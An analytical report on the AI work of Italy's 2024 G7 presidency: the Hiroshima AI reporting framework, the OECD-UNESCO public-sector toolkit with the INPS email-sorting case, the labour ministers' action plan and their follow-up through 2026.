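# Italy's 2024 G7 presidency and artificial intelligence

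## How the AI commitments were made, from Verona to Apulia

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates among the seven countries every calendar year, and Italy held it in 2024. Its government made artificial intelligence (AI) one of the main subjects of the year. The three main products were a toolkit for governments that use AI, an action plan on AI in the world of work, and an AI Hub in Rome, aimed at Africa, which Italy runs with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). There were also some smaller products, chiefly a report on AI in small firms and a questionnaire through which AI developers describe how they manage risk.

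### What a G7 presidency can do

The G7 has no founding treaty, no budget and no means of enforcement. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda, hosts the meetings, chooses the guests and leads the drafting of the joint texts. Leaders issue a communiqué, and ministers issue a declaration or statement. These texts bind governments politically at most. Every member has to accept the wording, so the choice of verb matters. Leaders can commit themselves to something, tell ministers to produce it, "look forward" to it, or "welcome" it without assigning anyone any work.

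Organisations with staff do most of the work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, does much of the G7's analysis and drafting on AI. In 2024 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helped with the Toolkit, and UNDP helped with the Hub. This arrangement suits the G7 because its chair changes every January, and projects hosted by the OECD can continue after the presidency that ordered them ends.

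Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, its joint work on the most advanced AI systems, and agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop them. The code consists of 11 actions, which cover matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Developers follow the code voluntarily, and at the end of 2023 outsiders had no regular way to find out whether they did, so Italy inherited the task of creating one.

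Six products passed through the meetings of 2024, at different speeds:

| Product | March, Verona and Trento | June, Apulia | By the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit for AI in the public sector | Ministers expect it within the year | Leaders welcome it | OECD and UNESCO deliver it in October |
| Action plan on AI at work | No mention | Leaders ask labour ministers to write it | Labour ministers adopt it in September |
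| AI Hub | Italy proposes it | Leaders welcome Italy's decision to found it | Italy and UNDP are still designing it |
| Report on small firms | Ministers endorse Italy's proposal | Leaders promise cooperation on small firms | Italy presents it in October |
| Reporting framework for AI developers | Ministers promise monitoring tools | Leaders await a pilot | The pilot is over, the launch still to come |
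| Brand for participating companies | No mention | Leaders promise to work towards one | Ministers are still working towards one |

### Verona and Trento, March 2024

The G7 ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs met first, on 14 and 15 March. Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister of enterprises and "Made in Italy", and Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the Italian prime minister's office, co-chaired the meeting. Italy invited Brazil, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, along with the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy.

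The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) supported some of Italy's ideas more strongly than others. The ministers endorsed a report, due by the end of the year, on why companies, especially micro, small and medium-sized ones, do or do not adopt AI. They expected the Toolkit before the presidency ended. The AI Hub was still a proposal, on which Italy was "pleased to continue gathering ideas". The ministers also promised to develop tools, with the OECD's support, for monitoring how developers apply the Hiroshima code, but only those that had volunteered.

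The UK government (2024) listed four annexes to the declaration. One is a joint statement on undersea cables and other connectivity. The other three set out further work, with an outline of the Toolkit, the next steps for the Hiroshima process, and plans for a compendium of digital government services and a comparison of how members handle digital identity. The ministers also acknowledged that policy instruments may vary across the G7.

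### The leaders' text in Apulia

The leaders met from 13 to 15 June at Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Apulia, and adopted a single communiqué of 19,795 words. In *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2024) counted 469 commitments in it for the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks what the G7 promises and does. He put the number on AI at 24, but his breakdown (21 in the section on AI and technology, one under health and three in the preamble) adds up to 25, the figure in a later tally by the group. The Hiroshima summit had produced six AI commitments. These counts give a promise to "work towards" something the same weight as a promise to do it.

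The G7 leaders promised to make their approaches to regulating AI more interoperable, which roughly means that a company that meets one member's rules should not have to start again to meet another's. Common rules were not feasible because the EU had just agreed a binding AI Act, while the United States relied on an executive order and the United Kingdom on general principles. The leaders therefore repeated the ministers' proviso that approaches may vary, and offered regular consultations and an exchange of best practice.

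The leaders also promised closer coordination among the national institutes and offices that work on AI, such as the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan had recently founded. Their stated aims were a shared understanding of risk management and progress on international standards. They created no joint body for this and set no date.

The leaders were more concrete about the Hiroshima code. The OECD had been turning it into a reporting framework, in which developers fill in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. The leaders wanted a pilot in time for the digital ministers' meeting in October. They also proposed a "brand", a label that would let the public recognise organisations that take part in the reporting.

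The mandate on labour is the firmest AI text in the communiqué because it specifies who must act and what they must produce. The leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan with "concrete actions" on decent work, workers' rights and retraining. They gave the AI Hub less support. Italy, together with UNDP, decided to found it, and the other leaders welcomed the decision without promising money. The G7 (2024) still called the Hub a proposal in its summary of the leaders' 14 June session with ten guest countries.

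In June the leaders welcomed the Toolkit as something "that can help governments to deliver better services". The OECD and UNESCO published it four months later. Drafts may well have circulated among the governments by June, but no public official outside that circle could have read it. The leaders described the action plan and the reporting pilot in the future tense but the Toolkit in the present, with no hint that it was unfinished. Anyone who judged the summit by its communiqué alone would have counted the Toolkit as delivered in June.

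### The Pope's argument and the leaders' answer

On the afternoon of 14 June, Pope Francis spoke to the leaders about AI, becoming the first pope to attend a G7 summit. The Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains the full prepared text. In it, Francis describes AI as a tool that can do good or harm depending on its use. He adds that AI differs from a tool like a knife, which stays under the control of the person holding it, because an AI system can adapt to its task and make its own choices in pursuing a goal.

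Francis granted that machines make choices of a technical sort, picking among several possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference. But he held that only human beings can make decisions, because a decision calls for a practical judgement about what is at stake, the wisdom that Greek philosophers called phronesis. He argued that people who depend on the choices of machines lose the ability to decide about their own lives, and that human dignity rests on that ability. He therefore demanded that governments protect a space for human control over what AI programs choose.

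Francis applied this to courts and to war. When deciding whether to grant a prisoner home confinement, some judges use programs that predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. These programs rely on categories of data, which may include ethnic origin and credit rating, and any prejudice in the categories carries over into the prediction. They also cannot account for how people change. On war, Francis wrote that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and ultimately to ban them, starting with a commitment to more human control.

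In their text on military AI, the leaders recognised the need for a framework for responsible development and use, but they did not include a ban. They welcomed the states that had endorsed two non-binding documents and encouraged more to do so: the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and the Call to Action from REAIM, a series of international conferences on military AI. In the summary of the session, the leaders thanked Francis for an intervention that had "enriched and steered the discussion", but did not mention weapons. Officials normally negotiate most of a communiqué before the leaders arrive, so a speech on the second day had little chance of changing it.

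The leaders and Francis differ over what could make an autonomous weapon acceptable. The leaders rely on existing international law, above all humanitarian law, which requires militaries to distinguish combatants from civilians and keep force proportionate. That standard concerns how a weapon performs and how soldiers use it, so better engineering might in principle meet it. Francis objects to a machine making the choice to kill, so his objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

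A defence ministry could fairly reply that the commander who sends such a weapon into a defined area has already decided, and the machine only carries out the decision. Francis partly answered this when he warned that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI will fully control it. A commander who cannot foresee whom the weapon will kill has arguably not decided on that death. But Francis did not say how much control would be enough, and the drafters of any treaty would have to start with that question. The leaders' position has a different weakness, since each government still judges its own conduct and the documents the leaders cite create no one to check it.

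The leaders came much closer to him on courts. They wrote that AI systems must not interfere with judges' decision-making power. The communiqué therefore contains the principle that some decisions belong to people, but applies it to courts and not to the battlefield.

### Rome and Cernobbio, October 2024

By the autumn the two Italian chairs, Urso and Butti, had divided the work. Urso hosted the industry and technology ministers in Rome on 10 October, and Butti hosted the digital ministers in Cernobbio, on Lake Como, on 15 October. The labour ministers, whose meeting in Cagliari was outside both men's fields, had already adopted the action plan in September.

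The Rome meeting ended with a chair's summary, which carries less weight than a joint declaration because the host issues it alone. The G7 (2024) chair reported that ministers welcomed the finished report on small firms. Italy and UNDP announced "significant progress" in designing the AI Hub and named its fields as agriculture, health, infrastructure, education and training, water, and energy. Egypt, Kenya, South Africa and Tunisia contributed to the discussion of digital development in Africa.

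At Cernobbio the ministers adopted a joint statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024). The Toolkit, the compendium of digital services and the comparison of digital identity systems, all ordered in March, were due at this meeting and were ready. Seven months is quick for an international document, and on this narrow measure the Italian presidency did well.

The reporting framework was further from completion. Italy's account of the pilot appears in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft questionnaire, including developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. No organisation from Italy or France took part. The pilot ended on 6 September, but the overview gives its start date as 9 July and the ministers'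 statement gives 19 July. For the rest of the year, the OECD was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, reduce duplication, build an online form and propose a brand. At Cernobbio, the ministers still looked forward to "continuing to work towards" that brand and were no closer to it than the leaders had been in June.

### The reporting framework and its brand

The OECD launched the framework in February 2025, a few weeks after Italy handed the G7 chair to Canada. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reported at the time in *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* that participants would appear under a Hiroshima AI Process brand on the OECD's AI website. It listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that had pledged to report.

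The brand offers limited assurance. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to commit to the code and answer every question to be listed, and to report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true, and the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that acted inconsistently with its report, but someone else would have to discover the discrepancy and bring it to the OECD.

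Participation has grown since the first round, which brought 25 reports. On 28 May 2026, on the margins of a G7 meeting in Paris, the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, so a small firm that only uses AI is no longer asked questions meant for a laboratory. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports dated 2026, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

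On the same list, nine of the organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had filed nothing newer, although the twelve months had passed and both companies had pledged in May to use the new version. Ten of the 35 reports from 2026 came from French organisations, after none in 2025, which suggests that a presidency can at least mobilise its own country's companies. No Italian organisation had reported in either year. The reporting organisations range from the largest AI laboratories to a preparatory school in South Korea, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much frontier AI development the framework reaches.

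### The small-firms report and its successors

*G7 Report on Driving Factors and Challenges of AI Adoption* (Spallone and Bandiera, 2024) presents the G7 governments' joint work on small firms. Spallone came from Urso's ministry and Bandiera from an Italian technology centre for manufacturers. The report takes its adoption rates from official surveys collected by the OECD because private surveys tend to give higher figures. Private surveys often cover industries where interest in AI is already high, miss the smallest firms and attract volunteers with advanced technology. The official figures show higher adoption among large companies. Employers named cost most often as the obstacle, followed by missing skills and scepticism about the technology, and named government regulation least often. Only 8% of small and medium-sized firms trained their staff in digital skills internally, and 6% sent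 them to outside courses. In a separate survey of 200 Italian firms, 19% had introduced AI or were considering it.

Their advice to firms is sensible and unsurprising. Firms should train their people, digitise their operating data before buying AI, choose the few uses with the best return, and weigh building a system against buying one. Governments should pay for computing capacity that small firms can share, support training and promote common technical standards. The advice sets no deadline, budget or target that a government could fail to meet. The survey of national policies wrongly lists Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as implemented, when the bill was still before Parliament; it lapsed in January 2025.

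Canada nonetheless built on the report. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, G7 leaders issued a separate Statement on AI for Prosperity (G7, 2025), whose AI Adoption Roadmap for small and medium-sized firms cites the Italian report as its starting point. For the public sector, Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge", and the leaders agreed to set up a network of government AI experts and a catalogue of open-source tools that members can share. They also asked ministers for a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. They promised to advance the Italian action plan on work through a voluntary compendium of best practices, and to align their efforts in developing countries through several initiatives, including the AI Hub.

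The G7 Research Group counted 47 commitments on AI, 36% of the summit's total. The emphasis had moved towards getting firms and governments to use AI, and the standard wording changed slightly with it, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2024 to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" in 2025. The word "safe" remained only in the title of the Italian action plan.

The roadmap led to an SME AI Adoption Blueprint, which the G7 (2025) industry and digital ministers welcomed in Montréal on 9 December 2025. They again named the Italian report as its basis. Much of the advice is the same, including that on shared computing, training and open-source models. The ministers added worked examples from member countries and an OECD classification of firms by how they use AI, designed to help governments fit their support to the type of firm. The Government of Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*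 puts AI use in Germany at 28.2% of medium-sized companies and 16.9% of small ones. In Italy and France, under 10% of small companies used it. The gap that Spallone and Bandiera described remained, though a year is a short time for a report to close it.

### France's presidency in 2026

Two years later, France continued more of this work than one might expect. The digital ministers' declaration (G7, 2026), adopted in Paris on 29 May, credited Italy and Canada with advancing the reporting framework, commended its second version and promised further alignment of efforts through the AI Hub. The ministers also drew on the small-firms report for a new readiness tool that lets small companies assess their own knowledge of AI. The 2024 report has thus led to a blueprint in 2025 and a self-assessment in 2026. This is good evidence of continuity between presidencies, but it does not yet show what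 small firms do in practice.

At the leaders' summit in Évian in June, the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended a working session for the first time (G7 Research Group, 2026). In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information because of what the newest models can do. The statement does not mention any of the products of Italy's presidency.

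The Toolkit gets the least attention in these texts. The leaders at Kananaskis and the ministers in Paris both dealt with AI in government, the Toolkit's subject, but neither group named the Toolkit.

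## Using the toolkit for AI in government

The Toolkit began as a one-page annex to the ministers' declaration of March 2024. In this annex, the G7's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, ministers asked for guidance that would help officials judge whether AI suits a given public task, identify the skills and job profiles that governments need, and survey the policies they may have to adopt. The guidance was meant to "translate principles for safe, secure, and trustworthy AI into actionable policies". The OECD and UNESCO had already published principles on matters such as human rights and transparency, but officials could not decide from principles alone whether to launch a particular system.

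Italy sent the G7 members a questionnaire in April 2024. It had 21 questions, most of them multiple choice, and most answers needed supporting evidence. The OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) combines the answers with the two organisations' earlier work.

This method relies on what governments report about themselves, so it cannot show whether a practice works, how often it fails or what citizens think of it. Governments picked their own examples and had little reason to report failures. They also helped to shape the key messages and reviewed the text, so sharp criticism of any member was unlikely. The answers also go out of date quickly. The Toolkit lists President Biden's 2023 executive order as the American AI strategy, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

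### From strategy to monitoring

An official starting from scratch would first have to decide what the government wants to use AI for, and whether to set this out in a separate strategy or in a chapter of the national one. The OECD and UNESCO advise governments to set clear objectives tied to expected benefits, and to consult early with the people who will use the services. Italy included ten principles for public bodies in its digitalisation plan for 2024–2026. The first is to automate repetitive tasks and use the savings to improve services. The second is to assess each system's risks using the categories of the EU's AI Act.

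About half of the G7 members spread responsibility for government AI over several institutions, and the rest have a lead body. The toolkit recommends coordinating across ministries under either arrangement. Germany's interior ministry was setting up an advisory centre for the whole federal administration. The centre began with a database of planned and existing AI systems and a test of shared infrastructure for large language models.

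Governments also have to choose how much data and computing capacity to share. For computing, the OECD and UNESCO suggest asking how much capacity the country has, how much its strategy requires and how it compares with other countries. For data, they recommend common standards, so that one agency's system can read another's records. In 2022, France passed a law that makes it easier for administrations to exchange data, with the aim that citizens never have to supply information the state already holds.

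Governments can gain AI skills by training their existing staff or by competing for specialists with companies that pay more. The Toolkit distinguishes the skills for building AI systems, such as programming and data analysis, from those for using them, such as critical thinking and a basic understanding of what AI does badly, and governments need both. Japan runs workshops in which central-government staff practise with text-generating AI. Its Digital Agency also publishes the lessons from government trials, including that the technology can help with repetitive work that divides easily into steps.

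Most governments will also buy some of their AI. Their purchasing teams often have no part in designing the systems, which makes the systems harder to check, and ordinary tendering is slow for a technology that changes this fast. The OECD and UNESCO therefore favour more flexible procedures, written guidelines and closer work with outside experts. Since 2020 the United Kingdom has run a purchasing system for AI in which suppliers accept standard terms on data protection and intellectual property and commit to ethical standards. Buyers receive guidance on what to ask in their tenders about fairness, bias and explainability.

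Canada has the strictest safeguard of the Toolkit's examples. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people's rights, interests or privileges. Departments must complete a risk questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before launching a system and again when they change it significantly. People affected by a decision can ask for a plain-language explanation of how the algorithm handled their case. The Toolkit's general advice is looser. It advises governments to assess the impact of algorithms, manage the risks and be open about their use.

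The Toolkit advises officials to set performance measures at the start of a project and to give outside bodies, such as audit offices, a role in checking the system after launch. In the United States, federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which had more than 700 entries by September 2023. From 2024, agencies also had to describe the risks of each use and how they reduce them. No G7 member reported a national policy for auditing government AI. The Toolkit's example of auditing is a New York City law on AI in employment decisions.

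### A project in five stages

The last chapter of the Toolkit moves from governments to individual projects, which it divides into five stages: framing the problem, ideating, prototyping, piloting and scaling up. Monitoring and consultation continue throughout. About half of the AI uses that members reported aim to make internal work more efficient. One of these, a system built by INPS, Italy's social security institute, is publicly documented in enough detail to follow through the stages. It reads incoming certified email, the Italian equivalent of registered post, and forwards it to the right employee.

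Framing means defining the problem and measuring it before choosing a technology. The OECD and UNESCO warn that officials often start with AI and then look for a use. INPS had a real problem, which its developers described in *An AI-powered classification email system to help the Italian Public Administration* (2021), an entry in a list of notable projects from IRCAI, a UNESCO-backed research centre in Slovenia. More than 4 million emails a year reached 450 local INPS offices, and an employee needed three minutes on average to analyse each one, for a total of about 25,000 eight-hour working days a year.

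In the ideating stage, officials compare AI with other solutions and check that they have suitable data. INPS had plenty, and trained its model on more than 100,000 emails, according to IRCAI. The developers found that older text-sorting methods performed about as well as transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They chose a transformer, Google's BERT, because it could be adapted to other tasks later. That is a reasonable choice, but sorting emails alone did not require it. The developers also compared only machine-learning methods, though a web form on which senders pick their subject might have removed part of the problem without AI.

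A prototype is an early version that lets officials test whether the idea works and the data are good enough, and address privacy and security before anyone depends on the system. The INPS prototype could correctly classify about 40% of the emails. The developers expected this to save more than 10,000 working days a year. That estimate is plausible, since handling 1.6 million emails at three minutes each takes 10,000 eight-hour days. They kept the system on INPS's own servers to protect personal data. They also argued that it reduced bias because people no longer read the messages. This argument is weak, because a model trained on an institution's own records can reproduce the institution's mistakes.

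Piloting means using the system in real but limited conditions. INPS planned to start in several cities. By November 2024 the system was running in ten, including Rome, Milan and Naples, and had processed over 1 million messages, according to *INPS optimised management of web requests*, a page from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI).

Scaling up extends the system to the whole organisation. By this stage officials should be able to explain its decisions and say who is responsible for them. The INPS figures for this stage are hard to interpret. OECD OPSI estimates a saving of 30,000 to 40,000 working days a year across all offices. At three minutes a message, that would mean automatically sorting between 4.8 and 6.4 million messages a year, when INPS receives a little over 6 million. Either the system had improved enormously since it managed 40%, or the estimate assumes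 that each message takes longer. Another OECD page, *INPS’s experimentation on generative AI*, says the technology doubled INPS's capacity to 6 million messages a year, but this figure is suspiciously close to the number INPS receives.

| INPS email sorting | Before launch, 2021 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received per year | Over 4 million | Over 6 million |
| Reach | None yet, several cities planned | 10 cities |
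| Messages handled | None | Over 1 million in total |
| Estimated saving per year | Over 10,000 working days | 30,000 to 40,000 working days, if all offices are counted |

INPS (2024) listed the email system among its successfully concluded projects in April 2024, when most of the saving still depended on offices that the system may not have reached. INPS later said the system had sorted over 3 million messages, about half of one year's email, so the project seems to have slowed between the pilot and full scale. The OECD and UNESCO attribute such delays to outdated infrastructure, data that departments don't share, missing skills and unclear rules on data. The first two explain little here, because INPS had its own data centres and a large stock of training data. The published accounts don't say how many messages were misdirected, so an outsider cannot tell whether the system spread slowly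 because of caution or because of problems. Misdirected messages also reduce the savings, since a pension query sent to the wrong desk can easily waste more than three minutes.

The Toolkit overstates the evidence on INPS. It presents faster replies to citizens as a result already achieved, but its source is the 2021 entry, which the developers wrote some weeks before the system went into use.

### How actionable the advice is

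The survey of policies is the most thorough of the three tasks in the ministers' brief. It takes up 33 pages, compared with six for the stages of a project. The material on skills is usable but rather general. For example, the American list of competencies for AI work includes attention to detail and customer service.

The toolkit is weakest on whether AI suits a task at all, which is probably the guidance an official would need first. The OECD and UNESCO tell governments to consider several approaches and to choose AI if it is the most effective. They sensibly add that governments that do not use AI may have found that it does not fit. But they give no criteria for comparing approaches, no error rate that should stop a launch, and no standard a project must meet to move from one stage to the next.

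The Toolkit's firm tests come from other sources. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on others, such as systems that assess who is eligible for benefits. Canada's questionnaire is compulsory, but the Toolkit describes it without reproducing its questions or scoring. The Toolkit also only summarises UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which asks early on whether automation is the best solution. One of the cross-references to that assessment leads instead to a box about Italian data centres, which suggests the document was put together quickly.

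The Toolkit is best used as an annotated index to what G7 governments had in place in 2024. A ministry with no risk assessment of its own could use it to find Canada's and adapt that. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, one of the organisers, described the Toolkit similarly in *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting’s Joint Statement* (2024), as "designed to highlight trends, policy frameworks and multiple AI enablers". Global Government Forum's *OECD launches G7 toolkit for ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI* (2024) also presented it to civil servants as a comparison of members' uses of AI.

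The OECD and UNESCO leave choices open because, they write, institutional arrangements depend on each country's "existing institutional context and culture", and countries differ in their progress with AI and in what their institutions can manage. This reasoning is persuasive on governance, since a federation like Germany and a centralised state like France will not put the same office in charge. It is much less persuasive on testing, because any government, whatever its constitution, could measure the error rate during a pilot and publish it before scaling up.

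### After publication

In their joint statement, the G7 ministers who received the Toolkit in October 2024 said they were "confident" that it would help the public sector. Two smaller reports came with it. The OECD's *G7 Compendium of Digital Government Services* (2024) collects examples from G7 members and Ukraine, including the Italian digital identity that about 37.5 million people hold. The OECD's *G7 Mapping Exercise of Digital Identity Approaches* (2024) compares members' rules for proving identity online and finds them similar enough to support work on cross-border use. The ministers gave the mapping a more definite follow-up than the Toolkit, asking the OECD to circulate it outside the G7 and report back.

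The Toolkit entered the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies in July 2025, under the title *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2025). The listing makes it easier to find but doesn't show that anyone has used it. At Kananaskis in 2025, leaders agreed on a shared catalogue of open-source tools. This fits the Toolkit's advice to make successful projects easier to copy, but governments facing the same problem could have had the same idea without it.

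In the foreword to a later report on digital government, the OECD wrote that many public-sector systems "have struggled to keep pace" with AI. It has also launched an AI Policy Toolkit, which is separate from the G7 toolkit. This one covers AI policy in general and lets officials search for examples and guidance. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as non-prescriptive, so, like the G7 toolkit, it leaves the decisions to governments.

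A national guideline that borrows from the G7 Toolkit would be better evidence of use, as would a ministry that takes a project through the five stages and publishes the results. Italy is an obvious place to look. INPS now counts 59 AI systems in its operations and has classified them under guidelines from Italy's digital agency, according to Interreg Governance's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*. This inventory is close to what the Toolkit recommends, but it is mainly due to the national guidelines that INPS applied.

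## Applying the action plan on AI at work

Like the Toolkit, the action plan on AI at work leaves most choices to governments, although the G7 leaders had asked their labour ministers for "concrete actions". The ministers adopted the plan in Cagliari, Sardinia, on 13 September 2024, as an annex to their declaration, *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (G7, 2024). They described the plan as "policy options for G7 members to consider" and introduced each of its six lists as "actions to consider". They set no deadline, budget or target, and promised only to "work to advance" the plan.

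In the same declaration, the ministers adopted a second plan, on working conditions in the care sector, which they were "committed to implement". They did not use such firm wording for the AI plan. The difference may matter little in practice, because the care plan also consists of actions to consider.

The only check on the AI plan is the ministers' request that the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, "report back on our progress". They did not say when to report or how to measure progress.

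### The six areas

The plan contains nearly thirty measures, about a third of which begin with "encouraging" or "promoting". The ministers expected some workers to need specialised AI skills, but many to need basic digital and data skills. Governments could forecast which skills employers will want and offer jobseekers micro-credentials (certificates for short courses). They could also support apprenticeships and mid-career retraining, especially in small firms, and encourage AI companies to supply training with their products.

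On automation and productivity, governments could monitor AI's effects on the labour market and offer retraining and social protection to people who lose their jobs. They could also give small firms practical guides to AI and encourage companies to build tools that extend what workers can do.

On privacy and non-discrimination, the ministers worried that employers would collect much more data on workers and applicants. They proposed technical standards or best practices for testing AI that affects workers' rights, such as recruitment software. They also wanted governments to enforce existing laws on data protection and discrimination, and to adapt those laws if they find gaps.

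On safety, autonomy and dignity, the ministers noted that software can make jobs more tiring by taking over the routine tasks that give workers a rest from demanding ones. This area also contains the plan's toughest measures. Governments could strengthen labour inspectorates, back them with effective sanctions, and consider penalties for employers who neglect safety when they use AI.

The options on transparency and accountability would have employers choose well-documented systems, tell workers and applicants when they use AI, and explain it on request. The ministers made their firmest statement in this area: "Employers should retain the responsibility for decisions affecting employment relations", even when an AI system makes the decision. They put this sentence in the area's introduction, not in the list of options, so it reads as a principle. Under it, a firm that dismissed someone on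 the advice of software could not blame the software or its supplier.

The last area is social dialogue, meaning consultation and bargaining among employers, workers' organisations and governments. The ministers wanted employers to consult workers when adopting AI, and wanted unions and employers' groups to learn enough about the technology to bargain over it. They cited a 2022 OECD survey in which AI had better results for workers in firms that consulted them. The survey covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Firms that consult their staff may also be better run in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that consultation caused the better results.

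The ministers also discussed the people who label, review and refine the data used to train AI systems, including workers in developing countries. They wrote that companies have a responsibility to provide these workers with well-paid jobs, labour rights and a way to report violations. But the plan's only measure on this is to facilitate cooperation between richer and poorer countries. A government could also require its AI companies to disclose which contractors label their data and what they pay, but the ministers did not suggest this.

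### A firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a delivery company with 400 employees receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs and buys software that ranks them. Its recruiters read only the top 100. Applied to this case, the plan's options look roughly like this:

| Area | Government | Employer | Workers' representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Supports AI courses for recruiters and jobseekers | Trains recruiters to question the ranking | Agree the training with the employer |
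| Automation and productivity | Monitors how such software affects hiring | Picks a tool that helps recruiters do their job better | No specific role |
| Privacy and non-discrimination | Sets testing standards and enforces discrimination law | Tests the ranking for bias and collects only the data it needs | No specific role |
| Safety, autonomy and dignity | Gives labour inspectors the means to check and punish | Assesses the effect on recruiters' workload and judgement | Take part in introducing the software |
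| Transparency and accountability | Issues guidelines on oversight and redress | Tells applicants about the software, explains it on request and answers for the outcome | Ask for explanations and join the impact assessment |
| Social dialogue | Promotes consultation and bargaining on AI | Consults staff before adopting the software | Negotiate how the firm uses it, and monitor it |

The plan leaves the most important choices open. Governments can "encourage" disclosure by passing a law or just by publishing a leaflet, and applicants who don't know about the software have no reason to ask for an explanation. The ministers also called for "risk-based human oversight" without defining it. Recruiters at this company choose whom to hire, which could count as oversight even though no one has read the other 900 applications. A government could require recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked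 applications, or to compare rejection rates for men and women. The plan contains no such test and no threshold at which a firm should stop using the software.

Even the sentence on employers' responsibility does not clearly cover hiring. A rejected applicant has no employment relationship with the company, so its lawyer could argue that the principle does not apply. The ministers almost certainly meant to include hiring, since they discuss jobseekers in the same passage, but a court would want clearer wording.

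Social dialogue also does less for applicants than for employees. Workers' representatives represent a company's current employees, such as its recruiters, and may have little reason to bargain on behalf of applicants. Applicants depend more on discrimination law and on an inspectorate able to enforce it.

National law settles some of these questions in ways that differ by country, though all the governments described here could say that they are following the plan. The G7's *Compendium of best practices*, which the OECD and ILO prepared in 2025, describes several such laws. The EU's AI Act classes AI for employment and worker management as high-risk and requires risk assessments, good data, transparency and oversight. In Britain, people must be informed of significant decisions that software makes alone, and they can challenge them or ask for a human to intervene. These protections would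 not cover the 900 applicants if the recruiters' use of the ranking counted as human involvement. French employers must consult employee representatives before introducing technology that could significantly affect working conditions. The US government wants to avoid burdensome regulation and points out that AI could itself reduce discrimination.

### Reactions from unions, employers and civil society

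Unions liked the plan's content more than its level of commitment. In *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*, published by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), general secretary Veronica Nilsson called the plan a decent and fair way to manage AI at work. But she found the ministers cautious about risks such as job losses, and said they had "avoided being specific about what they will actually do".

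The Civil 7 (C7), which represents civil-society organisations, made a similar complaint. Its *G7 Labour and Employment* (2024) praised the labour ministers for involving C7 more fully than any other G7 working group had. But C7 wanted stronger legislation and concrete action, so that the plan would not remain "an appreciable declaration of intent".

The plan partly meets the demand for legislation, since the ministers accepted that governments may need to change their laws and consider penalties. They thought the evidence on job losses was limited but still proposed help for displaced workers. They left Nilsson's other point unanswered, because no member said which of the measures it would adopt.

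The business side was also broadly supportive. *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue* is a joint statement by Labour 7 and Business 7, which represent unions and employers' organisations from the G7 countries. They made seven demands, most of which have some counterpart in the plan, including human control of AI, a role for workers and employers in introducing it, and support for small firms. The plan has no counterpart to their demands for permanent national and local bodies in which governments, employers and unions would monitor AI together, or for workers to receive a fair share of the benefits, including productivity gains. The ministers mentioned fair distribution as an aim, but none of their measures would bring it about.

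Surprisingly, employers' organisations signed the demand on sharing the gains. They were more careful about collective bargaining, which the statement mentions only as one of the ILO's fundamental rights. But in TUAC's *Unions meet G7 Ministers in Cagliari*, Nilsson presented the statement as proof that collective bargaining will be critical to spreading AI's benefits.

The two groups called for concrete action and a multi-year follow-up mechanism. They offered to share news of company and sector agreements on AI, make policy recommendations and take part in regular discussions with the governments. They also welcomed the leaders' "endorsement" of the plan in Apulia, although the leaders had only ordered there that it be drawn up.

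### The compendium and the training hub

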